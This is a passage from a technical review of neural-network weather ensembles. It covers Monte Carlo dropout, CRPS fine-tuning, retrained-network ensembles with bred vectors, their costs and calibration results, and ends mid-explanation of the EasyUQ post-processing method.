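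### Dropout in training and in forecasting

A unit in a neural network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the result on. During training, dropout sets the output of randomly chosen units to zero, about one in ten at a drop rate of 10%, and chooses again for every training sample. The network cannot depend on any particular unit being present, so it spreads information over many. This reduces overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training data that do not recur. In *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026), training the weather network without dropout raised its 24-hour error by almost 18%.

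Developers normally turn dropout off for forecasting, which makes the network deterministic again. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the forecast many times from the same starting state. Each pass drops a new random set of units, so the forecasts differ. The method needs no extra weights or perturbed starting states.

Monte Carlo dropout also produces complete weather maps, in which the values at neighbouring places are consistent with each other. Garg and colleagues point out that methods that forecast a separate distribution at each grid point do not produce such maps. This consistency matters to flood forecasters because the total rain over a river basin depends on whether heavy rain falls at many places at once.

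### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Many sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well. Bayesian inference gives each set a probability according to how well it fits, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. A Bayesian forecast averages over all the sets in proportion to these probabilities, but nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights.

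Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that ordinary dropout training approximates Bayesian inference. They took a simple family of distributions, in which whole columns of the weight matrices are randomly set to zero, and looked for the member closest to the posterior of a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. Finding it amounts to minimising the usual dropout training loss plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each run with dropout left on therefore uses weights drawn from an approximate posterior.

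For $T$ runs with outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$, their estimate of the forecast variance for a single output is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\right)^2$$

The two sums give the variance of the runs, which represents doubt about the weights. The term $1/\tau$ represents noise in the data, meaning variation in the outcome that would remain even if the weights were exactly right. With $p$ as the drop rate, $N$ training samples, weight decay $\lambda$ and a length scale $\ell$ that expresses how smooth the modeller expects the function to be,

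$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Dropout weather ensembles usually include only the variance between runs and omit the data-noise term. In the earlier example of a storm that brings either 30 or 10 m/s, a network that has perfectly learned the conditional mean and has no uncertainty in its weights gives 20 m/s in every dropout run. The spread is zero, while the true standard deviation is 10 m/s, all of which belongs in the data-noise term.

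Restoring $1/\tau$ would add the same variance every day and everywhere, which could correct the average spread without showing which days are uncertain.

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa. Far beyond the training data, a network with dropout turned off gave a nonsensical value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the forecast was still nonsensical, but its spread was wide enough to show that it was unreliable. The theory covers this kind of uncertainty best. For a network with a different activation function, they shaded 8 standard deviations instead of 2 to make the spread visible, which suggests that the size of the spread depends on details of the network.

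### The spread of a single unit

A single linear unit is enough to see where the size of the spread comes from. It has inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$. Dropout removes each input with probability $p$ and divides the others by $1-p$, which keeps the average output unchanged. Each input then has a random multiplier that is 0 with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. The multiplier has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. The draws are independent, so their variances add:

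$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%, so the factor in front is 1/9, and the unit's average output is 10. If 100 inputs contribute 0.1 each, the standard deviation of the output is 0.33. If 4 inputs contribute 2.5 each, it is 1.67. The forecast and its error are the same in both cases, but the second spread is five times the first.

The formula includes neither the forecast error nor the amount of training data, although a true posterior narrows as data accumulate. Both can affect the spread only through the weights, so calibration depends on how the network learns them.

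This variance, like any random variation in a forecast, adds to the expected squared error, so training to minimize that error pushes the spread down. The unit can cut the variance without changing its average output by summing many small contributions, as in the case with 100 inputs.

Training with a loss that rewards the right amount of spread can increase it again. Suppose the outcome varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Training can add 100 pairs of contributions of +0.42 and −0.42 to the unit with 100 contributions of 0.1. Each pair cancels on average, so the mean output stays at 10. The variances add, however, so the standard deviation rises from 0.33 to 2.0. Dropout therefore doesn't limit the spread to small values. The spread can also change from day to day because the inputs $x_i$ change with the weather.

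### Early results with networks trained on average error

In 2022, Garg and colleagues ran the most informative early test. They trained a convolutional network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, on a 5.6° grid with only 32 by 64 points. Its input was the atmosphere at the current time and 6 and 12 hours before, and it forecast three days ahead in a single pass, without a rollout. They made 50 runs of each forecast for 2017 and 2018, to match the 50 members of IFS ENS. These are their results for a drop rate of 10%:

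| | Z500 (m²/s²) | Temperature at 850 hPa (°C) | Temperature at 2 m (°C) | Rain in 6 hours (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-skill ratio, dropout | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| RMSE, single forecast | 313.7 | 1.79 | 1.53 | 2.2 |
| RMSE, mean of 50 dropout runs | 313.0 | 1.80 | 1.52 | 2.2 |
| CRPS, single forecast | 194.9 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| CRPS, dropout | 155.7 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| CRPS, IFS ENS | 65.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

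The spread was less than half of what it should have been for every variable, and the rank histograms were strongly U-shaped. If errors were normally distributed, all 50 members of an ensemble with a ratio of 0.40 would fall on the same side of the truth in more than a third of cases, compared with 4% for a reliable ensemble.

Even so, dropout cut the CRPS by 12–20% compared with the single forecast. This is weak evidence of calibration, because even a badly overconfident ensemble can lower the CRPS substantially. If errors are normally distributed, an ensemble with only 40% of the right spread has a CRPS 21% lower than that of a single forecast with the same mean, and an ensemble with the right spread has a CRPS 29% lower. The measured reduction for Z500 was 20%, close to that of the overconfident ensemble. Garg and colleagues' two other methods, which learn a distribution directly, had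 a CRPS of about 143 for Z500.

With fixed weights, raising the drop rate from 10% to 50% would triple the spread. But Garg and colleagues trained a separate network at each rate, so the squared-error loss could push the spread back down. This probably explains why higher rates added so little spread while reducing skill so much.

Two years earlier, Bihlo (2020), in *A generative adversarial network approach to (ensemble) weather prediction*, had used dropout for 24-hour forecasts over Europe. Bihlo trained a network on four years of ERA5 data to reduce its absolute error and to produce forecasts that a second network could not distinguish from real weather. Bihlo then ran it 100 times with a 20% dropout rate and drew uncertainty bands around the mean. The bands had to extend 10 standard deviations either way to enclose most of the test cases. For a calibrated normal forecast, 2 standard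 deviations enclose 95% of outcomes, so the spread was probably several times too small.

Bihlo attributed the gap to unperturbed starting states, since every run began from the same ERA5 data. But the forecasts were also scored against ERA5, so missing starting errors can hardly explain a gap that large at 24 hours. The loss is a more likely cause, because neither of its parts directly rewards spread of the right size.

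The pattern of the spread was more sensible than its size. When the remains of Hurricane Lorenzo reached Ireland in October 2019, the spread was largest over the British Isles. It was also large along the western edge of the map, where weather enters from outside the region and the network has no information about it. On a day of thunderstorms in central Europe, the spread was much larger in Milan than in Lisbon. If such patterns hold generally, a user could multiply the spread by a fixed factor, as Bihlo did. However, the evidence for them comes from a handful of case studies, not from a comparison of spread with error over the year.

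Clare, Jamil and Morcrette (2021), in *Combining distribution-based neural networks to predict weather forecast probabilities*, trained a network to give a probability for each of 100 bins spanning a variable's range, rather than to minimise average error. A single run therefore already contained an estimate of the uncertainty. They averaged the probabilities from 32 dropout runs, which is a valid way to combine equally likely forecasts. For three-day forecasts of Z500 and temperature at 850 hPa, averaging reduced the error of the mean almost regardless of the network's depth.

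We can't infer much about uncertainty from the size of that gain. Clare and colleagues compared the 32-run average with a network trained without dropout and with a single run that had dropout switched on. The first comparison includes the benefit of dropout in reducing overfitting, and the second includes the random noise of one run. In Garg and colleagues' results for Z500, this noise would raise a single run's RMSE from 313 to about 337 m²/s². Neither comparison uses the same trained network with dropout turned off. In Garg and colleagues' test, that network was just as accurate as the mean of 50 runs with dropout on.

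Clare and colleagues also compared the spread of their runs with the error and found a ratio similar to Scher and Messori's. They took this as support for the method, whereas Garg and colleagues read the same results as consistent with the severe under-dispersion in their own forecasts. The spread across runs leaves out most of the information in Clare and colleagues' forecasts, because each run predicts binned probabilities, which represent the data noise that plain dropout lacks. Suppose each run's distribution has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the means of the runs have a standard deviation of 1 °C. The combined forecast then has a standard deviation of 3.2 °C, but the spread across runs is only 1 °C.

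The problem occurred in a full-size model as well as in small networks. Rühling Cachay and colleagues include the 2023 ensemble from FuXi, which has 0.25° resolution, among the dropout ensembles with too little spread.

### Training on the CRPS with dropout left on

Rühling Cachay and colleagues argued in 2026 that these failures came from the training loss, not from dropout. Their model, U-Cast, is a U-Net (a standard image-processing network) with 895 million weights. It forecasts the next state on a 1.5° grid from the two most recent states, 12 hours apart. They trained it in two stages on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2019.

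In the pretraining stage, the network learned for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to minimise absolute error. Dropout at a rate of 10% served only to prevent overfitting. The team chose absolute error because it equals the CRPS of a single forecast, so the later change of loss would be smooth. In the fine-tuning stage, which lasted 8 epochs, the network made two forecasts of each training case with different units dropped. The loss was the fair CRPS of the pair:

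$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

This loss is zero when the true value $y$ lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from $y$ to the nearer forecast. If the forecasts are 12 and 15 °C and the truth is 17 °C, the loss is 2 °C. If both forecasts were 13.5 °C, it would be 3.5 °C.

A very wide spread does not minimize this loss. Because the two sets of dropped units are independent, the network cannot ensure that the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth. About half the time both fall on the same side, and the wider the spread, the further from the truth they tend to be. The average loss is lowest when the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do.

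Pretraining took 7 days on one H200 GPU and fine-tuning took 1.2 days, or 15% of the total. Training on the CRPS alone with the same amount of computing gave a CRPS about 3% worse for 12-hour temperature forecasts at 850 hPa.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of the pretrained network with different random seeds, and their headline results pool the four. They scored 50-member ensembles started twice a day throughout 2020. The table gives the CRPS at 1.5°, with lower values better:

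| | Z500, day 1 (m²/s²) | Z500, day 3 | Z500, day 10 | West–east wind at 10 m, day 1 (m/s) | Wind, day 3 | Wind, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Cast, one network | 20.3 | 55.2 | 256 | 0.349 | 0.61 | 1.55 |
| U-Cast, four networks | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 | 0.345 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| GenCast | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 | 0.332 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| IFS ENS | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 | 0.406 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Even a single network beat IFS ENS in every column, by 9% for Z500 on day 1 and by 2% on day 10. The four networks together beat it on 93% of all combinations of variable and lead time, with an average gain of 5%. They were 0.2% better on average than GenCast, effectively a tie. GenCast, which forecasts on a 0.25° grid, had its clearest lead for 2-metre temperature and at 12 hours, where fine detail helps most. On data from 2022, the pooled version still beat IFS ENS by 4.5% on average.

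The ensemble had too little spread, mainly between days 1 and 7 and for Z500, sea-level pressure and near-surface wind. For humidity and 2-metre temperature, its spread was about as good as that of IFS ENS. Pooling the four networks raised the spread-skill ratio above 0.85 for nearly all variables and lead times.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with drop rates of 5% and 15%. The CRPS stayed within 1% of the original, but the 5% version had the best spread. By the formula for a single unit, halving the rate from 10% should reduce the spread by about 31% if the weights stay the same. The result went the other way, so the weights must have changed. Once the loss rewards spread, the drop rate can no longer be used to control it.

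### Was the loss at fault?

The algebra of the single unit supports Rühling Cachay and colleagues' claim, but their experiments do not test it directly. The obvious test would be to leave dropout on in U-Cast after the pretraining stage, measure the spread, and compare it with the spread after fine-tuning. The network and the drop rate would be identical, and only the loss would differ. They did not report this comparison, so the argument rests on results from different models:

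| Study | Training loss | Time covered by one pass | Networks pooled | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Squared error | 3 days | 1 | 0.34–0.40, rain 0.13 |
| Rühling Cachay and colleagues | Absolute error, then CRPS | 12 hours | 4 | Above 0.85 in nearly all cases |
| Diaconu and colleagues | RMSE, then CRPS | 6 hours | 3 | 0.94 |
| Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS* | RMSE, then CRPS | 12 hours | 3 | 0.99 |

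The first row differs from the others in its loss and in almost everything else. The newer networks are far larger and use finer grids. They also drop a new set of units at every pass of a rollout, so differences from one pass can grow in the next, whereas Garg and colleagues' network made only one pass. Pooling networks adds spread unrelated to dropout, because the networks differ from one another.

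These differences probably don't account for the whole gap, because a single U-Cast network was also less under-dispersed than earlier dropout models. More training on the CRPS, a loss that rewards spread, also improved spread with dropout unchanged. Diaconu and colleagues trained one version of their network on RMSE and then on the CRPS, and another on the CRPS from the beginning, with the same total computing. The two were nearly equally accurate, but the version trained only on the CRPS generally had spread closer to its error, especially at short lead times.

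Replacing dropout with another source of randomness tests whether dropout itself is the main cause of the under-dispersion. Rühling Cachay and colleagues replaced it with noise injection, the method behind several other ensembles trained on the CRPS. In their version, a vector of 32 random numbers rescales and shifts the signals inside the network. The spread generally improved, but the CRPS for days 1 to 7 became significantly worse. Diaconu and colleagues found the same trade-off in a different type of network, where dropout gave the better CRPS but slightly too little spread.

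Noise injection does not guarantee enough spread, however. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes an NVIDIA ensemble that was also trained on the CRPS with injected noise, and it had slightly too little spread between 24 and 200 hours. In Diaconu and colleagues' tests over days 1 to 3, raising only the learning rate for the main part of the network moved the noise-injection version's ratio from 0.93 to 0.96. Settings unrelated to the source of randomness can therefore matter about as much as the source.

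The loss probably explains most of the difference between a ratio of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and dropout a small part of what remains. For the rest, Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest that the dropout runs are too alike because they share most of their weights, while *FourCastNet 3* points to the lack of perturbations in the starting state. Overfitting could also contribute, since a network learns how much spread it needs from its errors on the training years, and its errors on new weather are likely to be larger. In both U-Cast and Otter, the Muon optimiser gave a better CRPS than the standard choice, but in Otter it also gave less spread.

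Cheon's model, Sonny-ENS, shows that these obstacles can be overcome. It has three networks, each with 69 million weights and each less than a tenth of the size of a U-Cast network. All its members start from the same unperturbed ERA5 state, and 10% dropout provides the randomness within each network. Cheon first trained the networks on the CRPS for single 12-hour steps, then on rollouts of 24 to 72 hours, so that the loss also covered the spread at those lead times. The spread-skill ratio averaged 0.99 over days 1 to 10 in both 2020 and 2022.

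That figure includes any spread from differences between the three networks. Diaconu and colleagues used a similar method and got a ratio of 0.94 with only nine members. Without a correction for ensemble size, a perfect ensemble of nine would have a ratio of 0.95.

Sonny-ENS had an 8.3% lower CRPS than IFS ENS in 2022, averaged over seven variables and days 1 to 10. Part of this lead comes from scoring against ERA5, because Sonny-ENS started from ERA5 and IFS ENS did not. When a smaller version of Sonny-ENS started from ECMWF's operational analysis instead, its CRPS was 9–14% worse on day 1 but less than 1.5% worse by day 10.

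### Where dropout creates spread and where it grows

Cheon also investigated where the spread arises in one of the three networks, using eight dropout runs from each of 121 starting dates in 2019. He measured how much the runs differed inside the network after the first 12-hour step and how much the spread in Z500 grew over the next two and a half days.

Dropout created most of its differences in the tropics. After the first step, the variance inside the network was 3.8 times larger within 20° of the equator than beyond 45°. The spread then grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50° N, compared with 1.5 at the equator. The map of growth closely matched the Eady growth rate (correlation 0.91), which measures how quickly mid-latitude storms can develop from the contrast between warm and cold air. The network amplified small differences where the real atmosphere does, although its training did not specify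 this. FuXi and Pangu-Weather did the same with perturbed starting states.

That correlation describes the average map, but a user needs to know how the spread changes from day to day. Cheon also tried to predict whether the three-day spread would be larger or smaller than usual at each place. For Z500, the spread at 12 hours explained 1.2% of this variation in spread. Adding that day's Eady growth rate raised the figure to only 1.6%, and adding 100 features of the network's internal state as well raised it to 4.6%. The source of the day-to-day changes in spread is therefore mostly unknown, and this test did not measure whether days with more spread also had larger errors.

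Dropout can also make individual forecasts too rough. After ten days, Sonny-ENS members had 31% more energy than ERA5 at the smallest scales the grid resolves for Z500 and 10-metre wind. U-Cast also had too much small-scale energy in geopotential, temperature and wind. This roughness does not necessarily worsen the CRPS at each grid point, but it matters to users who need a single realistic scenario.

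In July 2022, a heatwave took the temperature in England past 40 °C for the first time. Five days ahead, Sonny-ENS forecast temperatures 7.7 °C above normal on average over England and northern France, with members ranging from 4.1 to 12.1 °C above. In ERA5, temperatures were 9.35 °C above normal, well inside that range. The IFS ENS mean was closer, at 8.8 °C, and its CRPS for the event over lead times of 1 to 5 days was 0.33 °C, against 0.50 °C for Sonny-ENS.

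## Does combining separately trained networks close the gap?

Separately trained networks share no weights, whereas dropout runs of one network share most of theirs, which may be why the dropout runs are too similar. Retraining was the best of Scher and Messori's four methods, and pooling four copies of U-Cast raised its spread-skill ratio. Larger sets of networks, each run from perturbed starting states, have reached a ratio of about 1 at day 10, but their forecasts are still mostly overconfident in the first days.

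### Why networks trained on the same data disagree

Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and which one a training run reaches depends on its random starting weights and the order of the samples. In *Huge ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat each trained network as an equally plausible model of the atmosphere. Disagreement between these networks measures model uncertainty, but not the range of weather that could follow from the same starting state.

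To see what this does to the spread, write the forecast of network $k$ as

$$f_k(x) = \mu(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon_k(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the conditional mean, $b$ is an error that all the networks share because they have the same design and training data, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error of network $k$ alone, with variance $\omega^2$. The real outcome varies around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. With many networks, the individual errors cancel in the ensemble mean, whose squared error is then $\sigma^2 + b^2$ on average. The ensemble's variance is $\omega^2$, so

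$$\text{spread-skill ratio} = \frac{\omega}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}}$$

Better training and more data make $\omega$ smaller but leave $\sigma$ unchanged. In the example of a storm that brings winds of either 30 or 10 m/s, $\sigma$ is 10 m/s. If the networks' forecasts scatter around 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the ratio $\omega/\sigma$ is 0.2. If every network learns the conditional mean exactly, the ratio is zero. Adding networks does not raise the ratio, because $\omega$ does not depend on the number of networks.

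That result is for a single pass. In a rollout, each network feeds its own slightly different output back in, and the differences grow like other small errors. Suppose that after one day the spread is half the size of the error, and the error is 20% of the weather's normal variability. Suppose also that the variance of each doubles daily at first, then levels off at normal variability along a logistic curve. The ratio of spread to error is then 0.50 on day 1, 0.59 on day 5, 0.94 on day 10 and 1.00 on day 15. The ratio rises because spread and error approach the same limit, not because the networks improve, so a ratio near 1 at day 10 is weaker evidence of a good ensemble than the same ratio at day 3.

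### A controlled test in Lorenz 96

Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, separated the sources of spread in the same system of slow and fast variables that Hassanzadeh and colleagues used. Their forecast models contained only the slow variables, plus a formula for the effect of the missing fast ones, which they fitted to a long run of the full equations. They tried four kinds of formula:

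- a cubic polynomial with fixed coefficients and no randomness;
- the same polynomial plus random noise that persists from one time step to the next;
- a polynomial whose four coefficients come from a Bayesian posterior, with a new draw for each run;
- a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random numbers into one possible effect of the fast variables.

The Bayesian polynomial is the closest of these to a set of retrained networks, because each of its runs uses a different but plausible fit to the same data.

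For each of 300 starting states, the team made 20 copies with small random perturbations, about 5% of normal variability, and ran each copy 20 times with different random numbers or coefficients. This let them split the ensemble's variance into three parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{start}} + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

$V_{\text{start}}$ is the variance between starting states after averaging over the model versions, and $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between model versions after averaging over the starting states. The interaction is the rest of the total variance. For example, suppose two starting states give 10 and 12 with one version of the model, and 12 and 18 with another. The total variance is 9, of which the starting states and the model versions contribute 4 each. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which arises because the second model version adds 2 to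 one forecast and 6 to the other.

With the fixed polynomial, all the spread came from the perturbed starting states, and the ensemble was clearly under-dispersed at the equivalent of both 5 and 10 days. The Bayesian coefficients barely helped because there was so much training data that all the draws gave nearly the same curve. They added negligible spread until about day 15, when chaos had amplified the tiny differences between draws. The polynomial with persistent noise was among the best calibrated, but every ensemble became more overconfident between days 5 and 10 because the error grew faster than the spread.

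Kühbacher and colleagues also found that noise correlated from one step to the next gave much better spread than noise drawn independently at each step. Independent noise partly cancels out, so a hundred perturbations of size 1 add up to about 10, while the same perturbation repeated a hundred times adds up to 100.

Retrained weather networks should do better than the Bayesian polynomial for two reasons. Forty years of weather data constrain a billion weights less tightly than a long simulation constrains four coefficients, so the networks still disagree. Each network also keeps the same weights throughout the rollout, so the ways it differs from the others probably push the forecast in similar directions from step to step, like persistent noise. But the polynomial experiment shows that enough data can remove uncertainty about a fit without removing the variability caused by missing processes.

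### Twenty-nine networks with bred vectors

Mahesh and colleagues ran the largest test of retraining with full-size weather models. They trained SFNO networks on ERA5 at 0.25° with squared error. They chose the design partly for its spread. In lagged ensembles of 850 hPa temperature, a version with 1.1 billion weights had a spread-skill ratio closer to 1 than versions with 218 million and 48 million, and blurred less. They trained only on single 6-hour steps to avoid the extra smoothing that long training rollouts can cause. The forecasts still lost some fine detail in the first day, but no more from then to day 15.

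The team trained 34 such networks, each starting from different random weights. They then drew random sets of 4 to 34 networks and measured the spread at day 5 for three variables. The spread levelled off at about 29 networks, so they used 29.

To represent uncertainty in the starting state, the team added bred vectors, which are perturbations made from patterns that have recently grown fast. Each network had its own, because a pattern that grows in one network may grow less in another. The team scaled the bred vectors to 0.35 times the network's error at 48 hours, a factor they tuned on forecasts for 2018. Adding and subtracting one bred vector for each network gave 58 members.

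Each part of the system was first tested alone on 52 starting dates in 2018. The 29 separately trained networks, run without perturbations, had too little spread at first, but their spread-error ratio approached 1 at longer lead times. A single network with 29 bred vectors, each added to and subtracted from the initial state, had too little spread at days 3 to 5. The two methods therefore complement each other, because the bred vectors help most at first and the separately trained networks help more later.

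Mahesh and colleagues attribute the low early spread of the unperturbed networks to missing uncertainty in the starting state. Training on squared error would also lower the spread by averaging away variance, and this test cannot separate the two causes. Bred vectors add spread in either case, so better calibration does not show that they represent the right source of error.

The team scored the 58-member ensemble on 732 forecasts from 2020, a year they had not used for training or tuning. They scored it against ERA5 and IFS ENS against ECMWF's own analysis:

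| Variable | Spread at short lead times | Spread-skill ratio at day 10 | CRPS compared with IFS ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 | Not too small | About 1 | 12–18 hours behind |
| Temperature at 850 hPa and at 2 m | Too small | About 1 | 12–18 hours behind |
| Humidity at 850 hPa | Too small | About 1 | 12–18 hours behind |
| West–east wind at 10 m | Too small | About 1 | About equal |

With a 12-hour lag, a five-day forecast is about as good as a 5.5-day forecast from IFS ENS, so the ensemble is much better calibrated than it is accurate. Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge that GenCast and NeuralGCM, both trained to produce ensembles, have better CRPS and spread-skill ratios.

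The ensemble's forecasts of unusual heat in summer 2023 were about as reliable as those of IFS ENS at days 5 and 10. But when it gave extreme cold or wind a chance of more than 70% ten days ahead, the event happened less often than forecast. These cases made up less than 1% of the temperature forecasts and less than 0.1% of the wind forecasts, so they hardly affect average scores.

### What thousands of members add

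A neural ensemble takes so little computing power that it can be run at sizes no physics-based centre could manage. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used the same 29 networks with 128 bred vectors each. Adding and subtracting every vector gave 256 members per network and 7,424 in all. The study ran 15-day forecasts with this ensemble from every day of June, July and August 2023, the hottest summer on record at the time.

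The ensemble's size was chosen to reach rare outcomes. If the members follow a normal distribution, about 7,000 are needed to expect one that is 4 standard deviations from the mean. The real ensemble followed this rule closely for global land averages. Reaching 5 standard deviations would take about a million members.

The extra members improve ordinary scores only slightly. The CRPS of the huge ensemble was less than 5% better than that of the 58-member version. This is close to the theoretical result, in which enlarging a reliable ensemble from 58 to 7,424 members lowers the average uncorrected CRPS by 1.7%.

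The gain is larger for the probability of a rare event. In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of 58 members exceeded the threshold for extreme heat, a probability of 17% with a 95% confidence interval from 8.6% to 28%. In the huge ensemble, 1,340 of 7,424 members exceeded it, a probability of 18% with an interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. A town that acts when the chance of damage is above 20% could not tell from the small ensemble whether to act, but it could from the large one. These intervals account only for sampling error, so a larger ensemble narrows them without correcting any bias the networks share.

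More members also make it more likely that at least one resembles what happens. On 23 August 2023, Kansas City had a heat index of 43 °C. Ten days earlier, some members of the huge ensemble had forecast both the temperature and the humidity of that day, but no member of IFS ENS had. Other members forecast a hotter, drier day or no heatwave. Scientists can compare such members to study why a heatwave develops. Forecasters benefit less, because nobody knows in advance which member will be right.

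The team also counted how often temperatures in warmer-than-normal conditions exceeded every ensemble member. Temperatures exceeded all IFS ENS members in 3.5% of these cases, and the huge ensemble covered the vast majority of those misses. Most of that difference comes from ensemble size. The true temperature should exceed all 50 members of a perfectly reliable ensemble in 1 case in 51 overall, or in 3–4% of warmer-than-normal cases if nearly all the misses fall in the warmer half.

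By the same reasoning, a reliable ensemble of 7,424 members should miss about 0.03% of these cases or fewer. The huge ensemble missed 0.32% even among the cases that IFS ENS covered, more than ten times as many. The team suspects a bias in the ensemble mean. One summer contains few independent heatwaves, so the exact factor is uncertain, but the excess of misses suggests that the 29 networks share errors that perturbing the starting states cannot reveal.

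### Cheaper ways to get different networks

Training every network from scratch is the simplest way to make them differ, but it also takes the most computation. U-Cast instead trains one network most of the way, then finishes training several copies separately. Based on its reported training times, training four networks this way took about 12 days on one GPU, instead of 33 days from scratch. Mahesh and colleagues rejected this approach because it requires choosing when to separate the copies, how long to train each one and what learning rate to use.

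Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Towards calibrated ensembles of neural weather model forecasts*, instead saved the weights at different points during training, using the same type of network as the original FourCastNet. They combined 90 sets of weights with 6 bred vectors to make 540 members, according to *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts* (2025), a summary from CW3E, the team's institute at the University of California San Diego. CW3E says the network needs training only once, but Mahesh and colleagues report that the preprint's weights came from three training runs.

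The ensemble was competitive with ECMWF's 51-member ensemble in both error and calibration, and Baño-Medina and colleagues found it better over land for surface wind and temperature. But the preprint covered only 50 starting dates, from 10 January to 28 February, so it doesn't show how the ensemble performs in other seasons. Weights from one training run are probably also more alike than weights from separate runs, since each set develops from the one before.

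NOAA built its experimental ensemble, MLGEFS, from GraphCast, a published network. *Understanding Similarities and Differences…* (2025), a preprint, compares MLGEFS with the physics-based GEFS. NOAA's developers first perturbed only GraphCast's starting states, which gave too little spread. They then trained GraphCast further on American analyses from March 2021 to September 2022 and on ECMWF data, producing 30 different sets of weights. They paired each set with one of the 30 perturbed starting states of GEFS and added an unperturbed control run, for a total of 31 members.

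The study examined two 16-day forecasts over the United States, one from February 2024 and one from July. MLGEFS had less spread than GEFS at first, matched it around day 10 and had more after two weeks. Both ensembles were under-dispersed until about day 10 and well calibrated afterwards. At 850 hPa, their spread maps had a correlation of about 0.8, and both ensembles had the largest spread in low-pressure troughs.

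Averaging the members helped MLGEFS less than GEFS, and on many days the MLGEFS ensemble mean was no better than the MLGEFS control run. A few members were also closest to the truth far more often than the others. If some sets of weights are better, the members are not interchangeable, and part of the spread reflects differences in quality rather than uncertainty about the weather. This is unclear from the study because each set of weights had only one starting state per forecast, so a member may have done well because of its starting state. Two forecasts are also far too few to measure calibration.

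The operational version, AIGEFS, keeps this design. It forecasts at least about as well as GEFS, but that result does not show how much of the spread comes from the weights and how much from the starting states.

### What the ensembles cost

The methods differ mainly in the cost of making the networks:

| Ensemble | Members | Making the networks | Running one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 SFNO networks | 58 | 29 full training runs, each 16 hours on 256 processors | About 1 processor-hour for 15 days |
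| The same networks, huge version | 7,424 | No further training | 45 minutes on 256 processors for 15 days |
| Baño-Medina and colleagues | 540 | One to three training runs | 5 minutes on one processor for 5 days |
| MLGEFS and AIGEFS | 31 | Further training of GraphCast | About 9% of the computing for GEFS (AIGEFS, 16 days) |

The first figure in the last column is calculated from the speed reported in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, which is 1 second per 6-hour step on one A100 graphics processor. The AIGEFS figure comes from Wang and colleagues.

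Each SFNO network took about 4,100 processor-hours to train, so the 29 together took about 119,000. Mahesh and colleagues then ran the huge ensemble for the whole summer, more than 10 million simulated days, in 18,432 processor-hours, less than a sixth of the training time. Storage was a bigger obstacle than computing. Twelve variables filled about 2 petabytes, and saving everything would have taken about 25. The team therefore published the networks' weights and the code so other researchers can recreate the members they need from the original random seeds, though exact copies may not be possible on other hardware or with later software versions.

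## Is uncertainty better learned from past errors?

Perturbed starting states, dropout and retraining all create spread in networks whose training did little to encourage it. Researchers can instead learn the spread from the errors of past forecasts, either by fitting a statistical model to finished forecasts or by training the network with a loss that rewards the right amount of spread. In published tests, both approaches match spread to error much better than perturbing a deterministic model does. However, a forecast can be well calibrated at every grid point and still combine those points into an unrealistic weather map.

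### Fitting statistics to a finished forecast

Bülte and colleagues tested their three kinds of perturbed ensemble alongside two statistical methods that turn a single Pangu-Weather forecast into a probability distribution. They fitted these methods to forecasts for 2018 to 2021, after the end of Pangu-Weather's training data. A network's errors are usually smaller on its training years, so a correction fitted to those years would understate the uncertainty.

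The first method, EasyUQ, is a systematic form of an option the town with the flood barriers already had, which was to look up what followed past forecasts of 68 mm. Few past forecasts are exactly 68 mm, so EasyUQ borrows from similar ones. It assumes only that a higher forecast makes high outcomes more likely, or at least no less likely. Suppose the town has five past cases:

| Forecast (mm) | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
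|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain that fell (mm) | 30 | 110 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Flood (over 100 mm) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EasyUQ's chance of a flood | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Taken literally, the record makes a flood certain after a forecast of 50 mm and impossible after 60 or 70 mm, which breaks the assumption. EasyUQ averages neighbouring cases until the chance no longer falls as the forecast rises. The three middle cases include one flood, so each gets a chance of 1/3, and so does a new forecast of 68 mm. Repeating this for every amount of rain gives a full distribution. With the past cases sorted by forecast, the probability of an outcome at or below $z$ in case $t$ is

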